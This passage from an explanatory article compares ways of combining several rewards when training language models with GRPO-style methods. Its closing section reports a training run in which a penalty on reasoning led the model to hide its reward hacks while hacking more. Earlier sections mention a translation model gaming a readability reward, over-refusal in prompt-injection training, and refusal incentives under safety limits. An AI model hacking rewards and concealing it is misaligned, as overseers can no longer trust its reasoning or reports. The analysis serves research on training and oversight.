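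One remedy is to leave out the division, so that the advantages are ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. But in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way to call software tools never learned the required format. It scored 0 per cent for format in a later test, compared with 76 per cent for ordinary GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that the division speeds up learning under certain conditions, because it adapts the size of the update to each prompt. Whether to keep the division therefore depends on the task, and it is riskiest where most groups contain no success.

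### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) also normalises each reward separately, but for a different reason. When rewards are summed, the one with the largest spread dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

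In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote the sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and the result scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the original model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GRPO's.

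Part of this advantage came from a flaw in the readability reward. When translating into Chinese, the Llama model trained with GRPO produced outputs that were not in Chinese 69 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent, and the judge's preference rates were 72 and 74 per cent. Rescaling the rewards once, using averages and spreads from an older dataset, also prevented the problem. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that giving the rewards a reasonable scale matters more than normalising them within each group.

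Giving each reward equal influence can also lead to little progress. In a test where a preference score conflicted with a target length, MO-GRPO left the Llama model almost unchanged, with a preference score of 5.28 compared with 5.26 before training. GRPO reached 5.56 but moved further from the target length. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the original model the right result when the goals conflict. However, a developer who cares more about one goal would need unequal weights, which the researchers left for later work.

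Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA use the same separate normalisation in GDPO, then rescale the summed advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Because the batch shares one scale, an answer that meets two goals keeps its larger advantage.

In the tool-calling test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Correct formatting rose from 76.3 per cent with GRPO to 80.7 per cent with GDPO. In mathematics, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and level in one. The largest gain in accuracy over GRPO was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where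 the smallest model scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 per cent before this training, so GDPO greatly shortened its answers while nearly preserving its accuracy.

Similar methods have worked in other settings. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains models to write several tokens in parallel, reports that normalising each reward separately left far fewer pairs of answers with nearly identical advantages.

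### Why separate normalisation doesn't always help

Normalising each reward separately can distinguish answers with equal totals. Suppose that, of four answers, A meets only goal 1, B and C meet only goal 2, and D meets neither. GRPO sums the rewards first, so it gives A, B and C the same advantage, 0.5. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that summing first always loses the distinction between answers with equal totals. With separate normalisation, A gets 0.63 and B and C get 0.37, because fewer answers meet goal 1. The method gives extra credit for the rarer success, whether or not the developer considers that goal more important.

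GDPO can't resolve a direct conflict between rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two of which meet only goal 1 while the third meets only goal 2. Each answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and add up to zero when weighted equally. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly and adds them before updating the model, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

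Separate normalisation also makes minor rewards as influential as major ones. Suppose one answer from a search agent is correct and well supported, while another is neither but uses fewer searches, repeats itself less and takes fewer actions. With five equally weighted rewards, the correct answer gets +0.71 twice and −0.71 three times, so its total advantage is −0.71. Training then makes the correct answer less likely, even if the three penalties are only 0.01 points each. To keep a reward minor, the developer must apply a small weight after normalising, because normalisation cancels any weight applied earlier.

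Verma's search agent had five rewards of this kind. Verma tried four versions of separate normalisation, and none did better than a sum in which the other rewards depended on correctness. Verma attributes this to correlations between the rewards, since an agent that searches well tends both to support its answers and to incur higher costs. The evidence is limited because one version crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma's method is also called GDPO, but it is different from NVIDIA's.

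Hu and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, using the seven coding rewards described above. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

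GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only for the largest model. CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, did best at every size. It keeps the ordinary weighted sum of rewards but divides it by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, not on their scales.

CorrGRPO's success casts doubt on the usual explanation for GDPO's gains. Like GRPO, CorrGRPO gives equal credit to answers in a group that have the same total reward. In the example with two answers, it gives advantages of ±0.5 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. It therefore has the fault that GDPO corrects, yet it scored higher than GDPO. Controlling the size of the updates may matter more on these tasks than distinguishing every combination of rewards.

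### Making one reward depend on another

Developers often find that a model improves on the easiest reward first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics test, the smallest model earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. For a model with 7 billion parameters, lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

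With GRPO, normalisation partly explains why moderate changes to the length weight make little difference. If two answers are both correct and only one is short, their total rewards are 2 and 1 with a length weight of 1, and 1.25 and 1 with a weight of 0.25, but the advantages are ±0.71 in both cases. GDPO applies the weight after normalisation, so a lower weight does reduce the advantages, yet moderate changes made little difference there either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

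A gate is a more direct solution. It gives one reward only if another reaches a set threshold, so a short answer gets its bonus only if it is correct. Suppose a quick guess is right with probability 0.2, while careful reasoning is right with probability 0.5 but always runs over the length limit. With a length weight of 1 and no gate, the average reward is 1.2 for guessing and 0.5 for reasoning. The gate lowers the average for guessing to 0.4, so reasoning becomes the better choice. In general, if guessing succeeds with probability q and reasoning with probability p, reasoning is better when the length weight is below p − q without a gate, or below (p − q)/q with one. The gate therefore leaves more room for error in setting the length weight on hard questions, where guesses seldom succeed.

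Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows its results on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy under both algorithms but also led to more overlong answers. It helped less on easier problems, and on the MATH benchmark accuracy stayed at 93.9 per cent with GDPO and fell from 94.1 to 93.2 per cent with GRPO. With the gate, the weights also became more useful, since lowering the weight of the gated length reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

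### Scoring by rubric

Many answers, such as medical advice or an essay, have no single correct result that a program can check. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one. If the developer adds up the marks, a medical answer that omits an urgent warning can score higher than one that gives the warning but misses two points of style. An answer that fails an essential criterion should therefore get no credit for meeting the others.

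Criteria can also depend on one another. For example, it makes sense to check whether a dog in a picture is brown only if the picture contains a dog. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses a checklist that accounts for such dependencies to measure how faithfully image generators follow a prompt. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev on faithfulness alone or on a learned preference score alone made the other score worse. Training on both with GDPO improved both, and raised faithfulness by more than the 6.8 per cent gained from training on faithfulness alone. This suggests that checklists can be useful as one reward among several, although a prompt for an image usually gives clearer criteria than a request for advice.

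### Safety as a limit

Safe RLHF (2023) learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep average harm within a limit. Combining it with GRPO requires care, because GRPO's normalisation changes the multiplier's effect.

Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and the last one is harmful. If the penalty for harm is 1 and the combined scores are normalised across the four answers, the harmful answer's advantage is −1.35, and the best safe answer is 1.08 ahead of the worst safe one. With a penalty of 10, the harmful answer's advantage falls only to −1.50, while the gap between the best and worst safe answers shrinks to 0.12. Raising the penalty therefore mostly weakens the training signal for helpfulness. A developer can avoid this by normalising helpfulness and harm separately and then multiplying the harm term by a chosen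 weight, but that weight no longer sets a fixed exchange rate between the original scores.

A gated reward that counts helpfulness only if the answer is safe gives the model no reason to refuse a request that has no safe and helpful answer, because a refusal and a harmful answer both score 0. The developer has to add a penalty for harm or a reward for appropriate refusals.

Hu and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks while resisting prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains malicious instructions. An agent can resist every attack by also refusing legitimate requests, so refusing too much is a failure too. CorrGRPO balanced usefulness and security better than GRPO did, but it uses a sum of rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that successful attacks stay below a chosen rate. DARC, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, does impose a limit, but it does so when choosing among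 a model's candidate responses.

### A penalty applied to written reasoning

A new reward term can change the evidence of a problem without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

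*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The fall in hacking terms therefore makes any improvement look much larger than it was.

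A larger penalty would not help. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average, a hack earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning a hack is k. An open hack then earns 1 − k, and a silent one earns 1. If k is above 0.6, the honest attempt earns more than the open hack, but the silent hack still earns the most. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

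In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less, but weaker evidence about hacking itself, because the quoted comparison doesn't include whether hacking also increased in the other run. The evidence for the penalty's effect and its size comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

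Added penalties don't always lead to concealment. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation test, a penalty for output in the wrong language removed nearly all such output. That penalty applied to the translation itself, so the model could avoid it only by writing in Chinese or by fooling the language detector. Google's penalty applied to the model's description of its behaviour, so the model could avoid it by changing the description while continuing to hack.
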